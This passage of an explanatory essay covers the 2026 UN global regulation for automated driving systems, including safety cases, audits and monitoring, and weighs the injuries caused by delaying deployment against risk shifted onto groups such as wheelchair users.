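On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum voted twice on identical rules because countries belong to different treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, countries that apply the regulation accept each other's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China added the rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition and leaves each country to decide how to bring the rules into its own law.

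The regulation will probably take effect at the end of January 2027 for countries in the 1958 agreement. The United Nations (2026) notified them of it on 30 July, and it enters into force six months later unless more than a fifth of them object.

An automated car must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance asking manufacturers to explain how they apply this standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Manufacturers could compare the car with a model of a human driver, as Waymo did when it estimated how an attentive driver would have fared in the Santa Monica collision.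 Or they could set out how a careful driver behaves, and RSS would suit that approach.

The manufacturer makes its argument in a safety case, which the authorities review. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the authorities also audit how the manufacturer manages safety and check whether its tests cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events.

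Neither Inside Global Tech nor NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists a formal proof among the requirements. A manufacturer could presumably include one in its safety case, for example to support a claim about braking distances. The rules don't seem to require a set number of miles either. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, they rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

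This arrangement is sensible for a technology that changes quickly, but it leaves a lot to the authorities' judgement. Someone has to decide whether a child running out from behind a parked car is reasonably foreseeable, which is the same problem as choosing V. The draft regulation's table of how pedestrians, cyclists and animals may behave should help. But two authorities could still judge the same safety case differently, and mutual recognition would let a manufacturer apply to the more lenient one. Publishing at least the assumptions in each safety case would make it harder for manufacturers to do this unnoticed.

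### The cost of waiting, and who bears the risk

If Waymo's comparison is right, keeping its cars off the road until someone proves them safe would lead to more injuries. At its recent average pace, the fleet drives about 150 million miles a year. Average human drivers covering those miles would have about 30 more crashes with serious injuries than Waymo's cars, and about 470 more with any injury. A RAND modelling study that Waymo cites found that deploying self-driving cars slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for nearly perfect ones.

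The argument is strong for self-driving cars because they replace human driving, which is dangerous, but it doesn't extend to every robot. A humanoid that performs at a tourist attraction replaces a human dancer, who rarely injures spectators, so delaying it by a year would cause almost no additional injuries. A dressing robot is harder to judge. Waiting is probably safer if the alternative is a trained carer, but someone who has no carer may fall while dressing alone in the meantime.

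The length of the delay matters too. Proving that a car will never hit anyone could take forever, but proving that two rules don't conflict might take only days, and nobody can sensibly object to so short a delay on the grounds that people would die because of it.

A lower average doesn't mean that everyone is safer. Philip Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that a good overall record isn't sufficient if the technology shifts risk onto vulnerable people. Waymo's figures show 7 pedestrian injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 93, but they don't show how many of the seven involved children or wheelchair users. If wheelchair users make up 2% of injured pedestrians, the benchmark would predict about two crashes involving them. If four of Waymo's seven did, the risk to wheelchair users would have about doubled, even with a total 93% lower than the benchmark.

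More miles would help only slowly. Over a distance in which human drivers would be expected to have two crashes involving wheelchair users, cars that were only as safe would still have a 13% chance of having none. Combining data from several companies would allow checks on smaller groups sooner, if regulators required crash reports to include the injured person's age and any mobility aid.

A proof applies to every encounter that meets its assumptions, so it can protect a group too small to show up in accident statistics. But those assumptions can also exclude the group, as happened with the running child when the theorem assumed that people move at walking pace. Before deployment, engineers could list the groups most likely to be overlooked in an average and check whether the assumptions hold for each one.
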